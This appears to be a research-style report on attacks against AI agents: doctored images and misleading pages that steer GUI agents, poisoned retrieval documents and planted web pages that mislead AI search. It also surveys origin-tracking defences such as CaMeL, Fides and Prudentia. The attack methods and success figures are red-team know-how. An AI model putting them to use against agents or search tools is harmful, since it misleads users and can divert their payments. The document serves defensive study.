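Doctored pictures tuned to attack one model had low success rates against others. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, tested an attacker who uploads a picture as an ordinary user of a website and cannot control where it appears. Pictures tuned against Qwen2-VL succeeded 14.11% of the time on OS-Atlas, a model built from Qwen2-VL. Pictures tuned against OS-Atlas succeeded 19.17% of the time on Qwen2-VL. The success rate was zero between LLaVA, an unrelated model, and every model tested from the Qwen family.

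These results support using a second model as a check, although Han and colleagues' pictures, described in the previous section, worked on unrelated models 5% to 24% of the time. The tests also covered small open models, so they do not establish how often a picture would transfer between frontier models from different companies.

Misleading pages transfer between models much better. Zhang and colleagues at Utah tested the pages that had succeeded against Qwen3-VL-8B on two models from other developers, leaving the pages and defences unchanged. With the element list, the attacks succeeded 84.1% of the time on Google's Gemma-4-12B and 94.7% on Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B. With only the screenshot, they succeeded 92.2% and 83.9% of the time, respectively. A false notice that a session has expired may work on any model that accepts such notices as routine, because it doesn't rely on a quirk of one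 model's vision.

The figures measure how often another agent obeyed, not how often a reviewer approved, and a reviewer looking for attacks may be more cautious. Even so, they give reason to doubt that an agent and its reviewer are independent just because they come from different developers.

Xu found a similar contrast between two attacks. The first brought a hidden window to the front where Claude Opus 4.6 was expected to click. It caught every click from that model, 57.8% of those from GPT-4o and none from Qwen3.6-plus, which aimed slightly lower. Xu notes that an attacker could move the window to suit another model. The second attack, an invisible change to the page, succeeded at least 91% of the time on all three models because it took effect wherever the agent clicked.

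Models also make the same mistakes when nobody is attacking them. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of leaderboard questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Some of these matches are due to chance, since multiple-choice questions offer few wrong answers. Models with the same developer or architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers. If this pattern holds for reading web pages, a stronger reviewer could make fewer errors than a weak one, but its errors could be more like the agent's.

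A reviewer that cannot see the doctored picture may still miss the attack. Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University had DeepSeek-V3, a text model, check each action against the user's instruction. On one site, this lowered the attack's success rate only from 43.75% to 36.42%. The check also blocked some legitimate actions.

Several agents working together can also reach the same wrong conclusion. In *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues attacked a system in which a coordinator and six specialised agents answer questions about pictures. They counted how often several agents gave the same or mutually consistent wrong answers.

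| What the attacker altered | Failures with consistent errors across agents | Failures confined to one agent |
|---|---|---|
| The picture or question | 58.8% | 40.9% |
| Messages, shared memory or links between agents | 49.8% | 48.6% |
| The agents' reasoning | 58.4% | 41.2% |

Anyone who treated agreement among the agents as confirmation would have accepted at least about half of these wrong answers. The agents shared inputs and also passed their conclusions to one another, so the experiment does not separate the possible causes. Some of the attacks also required access to the agents' messages or reasoning, which an outsider would rarely have.

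Zhou and colleagues also measured how closely each picture matched its question, using a model that places images and text on a common scale. The average similarity was 15.8% for the original pairs and 20.4% after the attacker altered both the picture and the question. The original score was low because each question concerned only a small part of its picture. A cross-check that rated better-matched pairs as more trustworthy would therefore have ranked the altered pairs above the originals.

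## Search results and tool outputs that repeat one source, 2024 to 2026

An agent that doubts a web page can check it against others. Before paying the City Electric bill, it might search for the company's payment details, find the same account number on ten websites and treat that as confirmation. But ten websites are better evidence than one page read ten times only if their content comes from separate sources, and search results seldom show whether it does.

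### How separate documents come to share a source

When documents copy one another, a claim can seem to have several independent sources but come from only one. This is called circular reporting. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student from New York, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to add "Brazilian aardvark" as another name for the animal. He meant it as a joke. Eric Randall reported in The New Yorker in 2014 that the name had since appeared in the Independent, the Daily Mail and a book from the University of Chicago. Wikipedia still included the name and cited a 2010 Telegraph article for it. Anyone who checked the citation would have found a national newspaper agreeing with Wikipedia, although a web search found no use of the name before Breves's edit.

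One owner can also run many sites. Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, its sites seem independent of one another but republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that about 40 of the sites are in Russian and have addresses naming regions of Ukraine, which makes them look like local outlets.

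Tools can also share a source when they query the same database or summarise the same page. DuckDuckGo, for example, gets most of its ordinary web links from Microsoft's Bing, so an agent that searches both may mostly be searching one index twice. If another tool then summarises the top result, the agent gets a third output without a new source.

### One party with many names

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) analysed the problem of one party posing as many in peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers store files or do work for one another. Such a network might protect a file by keeping copies on several computers, but if one computer can join under many names, it may end up holding every copy.

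A newcomer can try to prove that it is a separate machine by completing a task that uses computing power or some other resource. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest machine the network accepts can pass as ρ machines, rounded down. If the network tests newcomers at different times, the attacker can reuse the same resources for each test and claim an unlimited number of identities. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal the machines' resources are and how well the machines coordinate.

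Websites also let one party pose cheaply as many. At roughly ten dollars a year each, 150 web addresses cost about $1,500 a year, and a reader usually can't see that one customer bought them all. Counting websites is therefore a poor way to tell how many separate parties support a claim. Even counting owners can overstate the evidence, because honest owners copy from one another, as the newspapers did with the coati.

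### Repetition against credibility

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) measured how repeating a claim changes a language model's answer. The team tested 13 open-weight models on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations. Each prompt contained two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose an answer. The team then attributed the tables to fictional sources and recorded how much this changed the probability of each answer. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

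Next, the team put a government agency's table against social media users in three arrangements. The last column gives the average change in probability from the case of one user against the agency.

| Support for the social media claim | Answer the models favoured | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| One table, attributed to two users | Government agency's | 6.2 points |
| One user's table, shown twice | Social media | 30.0 points |
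| Two identical tables, each from a different user | Social media | 33.9 points |

The first and third arrangements contain the same evidence, two users who agree, and should have had the same effect. The second adds no evidence to a single post and should have had no effect. Instead, the result depended almost entirely on whether the table appeared twice. When the second copy came from a different user, that added only about four points.

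Telling models to consider the sources' credibility and disregard simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preference for the government agency. Schuster and colleagues got better results by training a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer with and without a repeated table, and combining this with a prompt about credibility. When government and social media sources conflicted, this reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2.

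The models had to answer without reasoning first, and the repeated tables were exact copies. As Schuster and colleagues acknowledge, a system could have removed such copies before the models saw them. Removing duplicates is much harder on the web, where a copied claim may appear in new wording.

Newer models vary a great deal. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models, including several leading commercial ones, on 500 invented scenarios with conflicting reports. In one series of comparisons, they first repeated a report, then had a second speaker pass on the same underlying record, and finally gave the second speaker a separate record. Only the last step adds evidence. The table shows how many percentage points each step added to the share of choices favouring the reported answer in the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios.

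| Model | Report repeated | Second speaker, same record | Second speaker, separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +2.7 | +1.3 | +75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | +42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | +6.7 | +35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +17.3 | +9.7 | +27.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | +8.3 | +20.0 |

GPT-5.4 came closest to the ideal. It barely responded to the repeated report or the extra speaker, but responded strongly to the separate record. The repeated report and the extra speaker added no evidence, yet their combined effect on Claude Opus 4.7 was as large as that of the separate record, which did add evidence. Repetition made GPT-6 Sol less likely to choose the repeated answer, which would be sensible only if repetition were itself a sign of deception.

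The models with weak responses could still identify the shared record. When Zhang and colleagues asked directly where the reports came from, each of the five models in the table answered correctly at least 97% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B scored 100%, yet a separate record moved its choices by only 20 points.

In another set of scenarios, the sources also differed in how often their earlier reports had proved correct. GPT-6 Sol's choices changed by 94.3 points with the sources' track records, but by only 0.7 points with whether the reports drew on the same record. GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern, at 10.9 and 70.2 points. Relying on track records is often reasonable, but it gives little protection when a normally reliable outlet has copied a false claim.

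In two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, arranging the same facts by source instead of in prose increased the effect of a separate record by about ten points. This helps only when the system already has information about which reports share a source.

### Poisoned documents and voting

Many AI search tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds documents relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou and colleagues studied an attacker who can add documents to the collection being searched but can't alter the existing ones. Adding five texts per targeted question to a collection of millions produced the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. The collection's size gave little protection because the model read only the few texts that best matched the question, and the attacker could supply most or all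 of them.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defence called RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into separate groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers. A malicious passage can therefore influence the answer from its own group but not the answers from the others.

A simple vote shows why this can come with a guarantee. RobustRAG itself combines keywords or the probabilities of the next word, since free-text answers rarely match exactly. Suppose that without an attack T groups give the correct answer and F groups give the most popular wrong one. Each malicious passage can change at most one group's vote, so k of them can at worst take k votes from the correct answer and give k to the wrong one. The correct answer still wins if:

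T − k > F + k, or k < (T − F)/2

With ten passages in ten groups, all correct before the attack, the vote can withstand four malicious passages but not five. The same limit, fewer than half, applies to a majority vote among ten sensors. If only seven groups were correct before the attack and one was wrong, the vote can withstand only two malicious passages.

Xiang and colleagues prove a minimum answer quality for some of their test questions, even against an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works. *RAGSentinel* (2026) describes this result more strongly, as proof that accurate responses are "always returned". In both descriptions, the guarantee holds only if the number of malicious passages is limited.

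Suppose all ten retrieved documents come from one owner who wants the agent to pay into a false account. The defence isolates each document correctly, the model reads each one accurately, and the false account number gets all ten votes. The procedure works as designed, but its guarantee holds only when k, the number of malicious documents, is four or fewer, and here it is ten. Five documents would have been enough to defeat the defence.

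A limit on malicious documents is reasonable for some collections. A company can restrict who writes to its internal handbook, and an attacker who breaks into one employee's account may be able to change only a few pages. On the open web, the limit depends on how many genuine pages could fill the top search results, which ranges from thousands for a popular question to almost none for an obscure one.

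Tests of these defences can make the same assumption. By default, *PRA-RAG* (2026) retrieves eight texts and poisons one (20%, rounded down). The method then samples sets of three texts and combines the results. With one poisoned text, 35 of the 56 possible sets (63%) are clean. With two, 20 (36%) are clean, and with eight, none are. A set that contains a poisoned text can still lead to a right answer, but the method has far fewer clean sets to draw on as one owner's share of the texts grows.

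If a system could recognise that ten documents had one owner, it could count them as one source. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) mentions a proposal by Rahadi to estimate which documents depend on one another and reduce the weight of clusters of copies. But similarity is a poor guide to dependence. An attacker can use a language model to write ten versions of a claim that share hardly a sentence, while two reporters who attended the same press conference may produce nearly identical stories from separate observation.

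AstuteRAG, a rival method that *RAGSentinel* describes, first prompts the model for relevant information from its training, then compares this with the retrieved documents. The comparison can expose a falsehood published after the model was trained. It is less useful for new or obscure facts, and the training data may not be independent of the retrieved documents. The Alliance for Securing Democracy warns that material from the Pravda network ends up in chatbots' training data. If so, one publisher could influence both the training data and the search results.

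Defences can also act before the vote. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) covers ways to train the search component to resist poisoned documents. This may reduce the number that get through, but selecting documents by how well they fit a question does not directly show who owns them.

### Planted pages that changed AI answers

BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested how little it takes to mislead an AI search tool. He explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that the test consisted of one article on a personal website with little traffic. The article ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and cited an invented contest in South Dakota. ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, repeated the claim.

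When Gizmodo later asked ChatGPT about the subject, it first named only well-known technology reporters. Pressed for real information, it mentioned Germain's supposed title but dismissed it, tracing the story mainly to "a single misleading or humorous source" that others had passed on. It linked to Germain's article and to later posts about the experiment, including one by Germain. By then ChatGPT could identify the shared source, although it had repeated the claim in Germain's own test. The coverage had also added more pages that mention the contest, much as newspapers had done for the Brazilian aardvark.

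A broader test suggests that how easily planted posts succeed depends on the topic. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, describes researchers who posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week, but posts on other topics mostly had no effect. A made-up concept, like a made-up contest, has no genuine pages to compete with the planted ones.

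*Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports an FBI allegation that an Oregon man and an accomplice defrauded dozens of women of $1.3 million. Manipulated AI Overviews allegedly helped convince the women that he was a professional American football player. A woman who searched for his name would have thought she was checking his story against an outside source, but if the allegation is correct, his story and the search result both came from him.

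According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, Google's spam policy now explicitly covers attempts to manipulate AI answers, though Google says this only clarifies existing rules. Enforcement may be difficult, and *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites Cornell Tech research on why the manipulation is hard to stop at its source.

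### The dispute over the Pravda network

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten leading chatbots, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). Sadeghi and Blachez reported that the chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. They argued that the network deliberately published for AI systems rather than human readers, a tactic that the American Sunlight Project, a research group, calls "LLM grooming".

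*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in Harvard's Misinformation Review, disputes both the figure and the explanation. On 22 April 2025, its researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, and just four of these used it to support a false claim.

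The type of question made a large difference:

| Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda sites |
|---|---|---|
| Three widely debunked claims | 96 | 0 |
| Five claims from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 |
| Five obscure claims from Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

The study attributes the citations to data voids, topics on which little reliable material exists. It also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure ones and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. These are good reasons not to treat 33% as the rate ordinary users experience. The lower figure also has limits, because all 416 answers concern only 13 claims.

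The evidence against deliberate grooming is weaker than the evidence against the 33% figure. According to the study, successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations across all types of question. But a campaign to flood the web would probably succeed first where few other pages exist, so grooming and data voids both predict the pattern in the table, and both can be true. Lawfare describes how a claim that spreads widely enough through fringe outlets can fill a data void, and how AI systems that summarise those outlets then reinforce the claim. The chatbot's several citations may lead back to one source whatever the publisher intended.

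In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published an analysis of 3,000 answers from five AI models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims, 52% refuted them, and the other 31% used the organisation's narratives without mentioning where they came from. The unattributed answers make circular reporting more likely, because anyone who quotes one passes on the claim without its origin.

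A month later, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. Every chatbot caught the falsehood when asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. The monastery attack had plenty of reliable news coverage, so that result is weaker evidence of how chatbots handle obscure claims.

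### Confirming one tool with another

None of these experiments had an agent call a second tool to confirm what the first had returned, so they don't directly measure how well that works. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues comes closest, because a tool often does what their second speaker did, passing on a record without adding an observation. But the researchers told the models which record each report came from. Tools often return an answer without identifying the database behind it, so an agent may do worse with real tools than the models did in those scenarios.

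As with a second model, the value of a second tool depends on how often it repeats the first one's error. Developers who control a test system could measure this by putting a known error in one database and counting how often the second tool's answer exposes it. Testing only on correct records would miss the problem, because the tools would agree whether or not they shared a source.

Even a phone call to City Electric may not be an independent check. If the agent takes the phone number from its search results, whoever planted the false account number may have planted that number too, and the person who answers will confirm the account. A phone number from a paper bill the customer received years earlier would be much safer.

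## Checking origin instead of agreement, 2025 to 2026

The old paper bill is safer than the web search because whoever planted the false account number could not have written the bill. Since 2025, several research groups have built AI agents that track where their inputs come from and refuse sensitive actions that a stranger could have influenced, no matter how many inputs agree.

### Possible writers

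Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe labels that list everyone who could have written a piece of data. If Ann, Ben and Cal can edit one document, and Ben, Cal and Dee can edit another, any of the four could have influenced a summary of both. The summary's label, W, is therefore the union of the two sets:

W(summary) = W(first document) ∪ W(second document)

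For a cross-check, the intersection matters instead. One party acting alone can make n channels agree on a falsehood only if it can write to all of them:

parties who could fake the agreement = W₁ ∩ W₂ ∩ … ∩ Wₙ

Adding channels that derive from one web page never removes the page's owner from the intersection, but adding the old bill does if the owner is a forger. The sets also have to include indirect writers. For example, if a newspaper article copies from Wikipedia, anyone who can edit Wikipedia is a possible writer of that article.

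Information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s, applies such labels automatically. In an agent it has three steps:

1. When a tool returns data, the system attaches a label that records the data's origin.
2. When a program or model makes new data from old, the result gets the combined label of everything that went into it.
3. Before a sensitive action such as a payment, ordinary program code checks the labels. If untrusted data could have influenced the action, the code refuses it or asks the user.

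Most systems reduce the list of writers to "trusted" or "untrusted". The last step doesn't rely on a model to recognise an attack, so making a page more persuasive doesn't help the attacker at that step.

### CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published CaMeL in 2025. It builds on programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between two language models. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads outside content, which goes to a quarantined model without tools. An instruction hidden in an email can then mislead only the quarantined model, which can't act on it.

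This division protects the plan but not the data that pass through it. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains this flaw, which Debenedetti and colleagues found. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes. Someone who can alter the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The agent then follows the original plan but sends the document to the wrong person.

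CaMeL's privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, and an interpreter runs it while tracking where each value came from. If the request is to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder, the program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract the address, and sends the reminder. The email is untrusted, so the address taken from it is untrusted too. If the policy allows messages only to trusted recipients, the interpreter stops before sending and can ask the user.

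The same rule would stop a payment to an account number taken from a forged City Electric page, and also a payment to the correct number if that number came from an untrusted page.

CaMeL checks each action only when it is about to happen, so if a plan's last step breaks a rule, all the earlier steps are wasted. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before it runs. For example, if a security team requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network, the check rejects a plan that disconnects one without an approval step and gives the planner the reason. The check is conservative about loops, so it also blocks some safe plans.

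The guarantee holds only where the system tracks labels. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found places where CaMeL can lose a label. They designed a small programming language that carries labels through every operation, and proved its guarantees in Lean, which checks each step of a proof by computer. The proof still assumes that someone has labelled the original data correctly.

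### Fides and tasks that need untrusted data

Costa and colleagues' system, Fides, plans one step at a time. It shows trusted results to the planning model and hides untrusted ones behind variable names. The model can pass a hidden value to a tool without seeing it, or it can choose to read the value. Once the model has read an untrusted value, Fides treats its later decisions as untrusted too and blocks consequential actions.

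The planner can also have a quarantined model answer a narrow question about the hidden text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among eight options carries at most three. Such answers are too small to contain a new instruction, so a policy may allow the planner to act on them, although an attacker could still make them wrong.

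The team tested Fides with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Excluding cases the team considered misjudged, attacks succeeded 152 times against an unprotected agent, 21 times against Fides with its policy checks off, and never with the checks on.

The table shows the loss in completed tasks when nobody was attacking. The second column counts tasks in which the agent must read the data to know which actions to take.

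| Setting | Tasks whose steps depend on the data | Completed without protection | Completed with labels and checks only | Completed with Fides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 5% | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 10% | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 44% | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Messaging | 43% | 93% | 20% | 48% |

The average falls from 84% without protection to 42% with labels and checks, and Fides raises it only to 50%. These results support the objection that ordinary work needs untrusted data. Many of the banking tasks, for instance, tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's trouble with hidden variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

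Coarse labels also contribute to the loss. Costa and colleagues marked the body of every email as untrusted, whoever had sent it. A model's answer normally takes the labels of everything the model has read, even parts that had no effect on the answer. Fides partly remedies this by hiding individual fields, which helped in every setting except travel. Another proposal is to find out which inputs influenced an answer and generate it again from those alone.

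Garby and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as with the checks off. Their own agent has an "endorse" operation that lets the planner mark untrusted data as trusted. It completed roughly twice as many runs as CaMeL did with checks on, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

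Much of that resistance came from planning before reading. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that the plan for the user's task would not include, so it would normally fail even without a label check. The other 47 combinations test the labels better.

Both successful attacks were on the same task, in which the user told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, the system blocked the attack but would also have blocked the legitimate payment. Debenedetti and colleagues had encountered the same kind of case with CaMeL and excluded it from the attacks CaMeL was meant to stop.

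Data with a correct origin label can still be false. City Electric could publish the wrong account number on its own website by mistake, and a genuine satellite signal can arrive late and give a false position. Finding such an error requires a second source with a different writer.

### A plan for a screen the planner never sees

Foerster and colleagues designed their cross-checks, which caught only about half of the disguised advertisements, for an agent with a CaMeL-style plan. CaMeL works most easily with tools that return data in a known format. A desktop is much less predictable, because a page may show a cookie notice, a login form or an error message, and the planner can't look at the screen to find out which.

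The planner therefore writes a branch for each situation it can predict. At each branch point, a perception model describes the screen and another quarantined model answers a fixed question, such as "Is a cookie banner visible?" The interpreter follows the branch that matches the answer. An average plan had 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. About half of the steps in an average plan were fallbacks that a given run never used.

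Writing the plan first guarantees that a malicious page can't add actions to it, but false observations can still make the agent take the wrong branch or click the wrong thing. How hard this is for an attacker depends on the plan. Closing a cookie notice is an easy target because almost every plan includes it, but redirecting a bank transfer might require several false observations that all fit one particular plan.

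Labels help less here than with tools that have a clear purpose. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but a click at a given point on the screen might close a notice or make a payment. Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's data policies for this reason. They suggest that future systems translate clicks into meaningful actions first.

They report that the design retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld. That figure comes from 109 tasks, apparently the ones that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the isolation. With the isolation, it completed 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 (28%) on the first attempt. The unprotected agent scored 37.7%, compared with a published score of 58.1%. The researchers attribute the lower score to their limit of 15 steps.

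The reported improvement for the small model UI-TARS is 19%, from 24.4% of tasks to 29.0%. This again depends on repeated attempts, here up to three. Counted the same way, a single attempt gives about 22%, slightly below the unprotected agent. Repeated attempts are useful only if there is a way to tell which one worked, and on a real computer a failed attempt may already have changed files or sent messages.

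The planner's quality mattered more than that of the model that viewed the screen. GPT-5 did best of the nine planners compared, completing 12 of 17 tasks. All nine date from 2025, so current models would probably lose less. Fides can also be the basis for such an agent, but it calls the planner again at every step. That version used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, while the CaMeL version used less than twice as many.

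### Asking the user less often

When a policy blocks an action, the system can ask the user to approve it. People who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading. Willison warns that even careful people make such mistakes, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing message in 2025 while jet-lagged.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, tried to reduce requests. Their agent, Prudentia, runs on top of Fides and gives the planner the policies in advance so the planner can look for a route that complies. The planner must also justify opening any hidden data. The table gives results for OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, with requests totaled over all completed tasks.

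| Agent | Requests for approval | Tasks completed without any request |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, approval for every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels and checks only | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| Fides | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Labels thus reduce interruptions as well as attacks, because the system asks only about actions that might be unsafe. Prudentia's advantage over Fides varied with the model. Requests fell from 36.8 to 19.2 with o4-mini, the 1.9-fold reduction that Kolluri and colleagues emphasise, but by only about a tenth with o3-mini.

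Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole document instead of approving each action that follows from it. For an email with a ten-item to-do list, one endorsement replaces ten approvals, but a careless endorsement also covers any items an attacker has added to the list.

In a second test, on copies of GitLab and Reddit, the team labelled each part of the accessibility tree by who had written it, trusting the site's own buttons and hiding users' posts as untrusted. Attacks succeeded in 15% to 61% of cases against an unprotected agent, depending on the model and site, but never against Prudentia, which needed no approvals. The tasks were easy for this method because an agent can comment on a post or upvote it without reading it. The method also relies on an honest website, because the forger of a page like City Electric's writes the buttons as well as the text.

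Kolluri and colleagues counted approval requests on the assumption that users would approve them, without testing real users, so it remains unknown whether people read requests more carefully when they get fewer. An attacker cannot stop the system from asking for approval, but might influence the text that the user sees. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the origin of the data in each request, because attackers cannot alter the labels that record it.

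### Channels that a page's author cannot write

The browser's address bar is the nearest such channel. The browser fills it with the address it has connected to, and the page can't change the domain name. But a page can display a picture of a browser window with a false address bar. In a 2007 experiment with 27 people, Collin Jackson and colleagues found this trick worked as well as the best lookalike addresses. An agent that reads the address from a screenshot can be fooled the same way, so it should get the address directly from the browser. It also needs City Electric's real address from somewhere other than the page, such as a bookmark or an old bill.

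A separately authenticated service can check the payment itself. British banks introduced a system in 2020 that compares the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account, and banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since October 2025. A forger's web page can't alter the result of this check. But the check is independent of the page only if the agent gets the name from another source. If the agent takes the name "CE Billing Services" from the page and the forger has opened an account in that name, the bank will correctly report a match.

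How useful it is to confirm a payment on another device depends on who writes the confirmation message. European payment rules generally require banks to show customers the amount and the recipient of an online payment, and to tie the confirmation code to both. If the bank writes the message from the payment order it received, the user can notice an unfamiliar recipient. The user should compare that message with an earlier bill, since the forged page will show the same details as the message. If the agent writes the message instead, the phone may repeat the false label from the page.

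### Checking a website from several places

The system for issuing website certificates combines checks of agreement with checks of origin. A certificate lets a browser confirm that it has reached the right server for a domain name. Before issuing one, a certificate authority typically asks the applicant to put a random value on the website and then fetches it. An attacker who can divert the authority's fetch request to another server can get a certificate for someone else's domain.

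An attacker can divert it by hijacking the route. Networks announce to one another which blocks of internet addresses they can reach. If an attacker's network announces the same block as the real one, some parts of the internet use the false route while others keep the true one. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) cites attacks on the cryptocurrency services KLAYswap and Celer, in which route hijackers obtained false certificates.

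The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and browser makers, adopted a rule against this in 2024 with no opposing votes. A certificate authority must repeat its check from remote locations at least 500 km apart, and each must find the same random value. The dates below are from the Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*. The last column includes the main location and assumes the authority uses the minimum number of remote ones.

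| From | Remote locations required | Remote failures allowed | Locations an attacker must deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2025 | 2 | Any number | 1 of 3 |
| 15 September 2025 | 2 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| 15 March 2026 | 3 | 1 | 3 of 4 |
| 15 June 2026 | 4 | 1 | 4 of 5 |
| 15 December 2026 | 5 | 1 | 5 of 6 |

The rule also protects the locations' independence. They can't share a cache of domain-name lookups, because an attacker who corrupted the cache from one location would deceive the others too. Since March 2026, the locations that agree must span at least two internet registry regions.

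Some members were unsure what this last condition meant. Bonjean (2026), in *Clarification on multiple RIR requirement for MPIC*, asked whether the locations had to be in different regions or only had to use addresses from different registries. Henry Birge-Lee, whose research at Princeton helped inspire the rule, replied that physical location is a much better guide to how traffic travels than the registry is. Birge-Lee added that even locations owned by one cloud company can be diverse enough to resist route hijacks if they are far apart. Sharing an owner matters less here because the threat is a false route, though a fault inside that company could still affect every location.

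Checking a website from distant locations doesn't help if all the routes meet before they reach it. An attacker who controls the network next to the server can answer every request, and the results from all the locations will agree. In October 2023 the operators of jabber.ru, a Russian chat service, reported that someone had intercepted its traffic at two hosting companies in Germany, using certificates from Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that had been checking domains from several locations since 2020.

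A hijacker can also announce a smaller, more specific block of addresses. Routers choose the more specific route, so the false one can spread across the whole internet. The Forum's ballot leaves this threat to other defences, such as signed records of which network may announce which addresses. These records let networks check the origin of a route instead of how many places can see it.

Another check of origin is DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures that domain owners can add to their domain-name records. Certificate authorities have had to validate these signatures since 15 March 2026 (CA/Browser Forum, 2026). A valid signature shows that a record came from the domain's owner, whatever route it took. But many owners don't sign their records, and the signatures don't cover the web page that holds the random value, so an attacker next to the server can still falsify that page.

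These checks establish who controls a domain but can't show whether that person is honest. A forger who registers a lookalike of City Electric's domain controls the lookalike, so all the locations will correctly agree and the forger will get a valid certificate.
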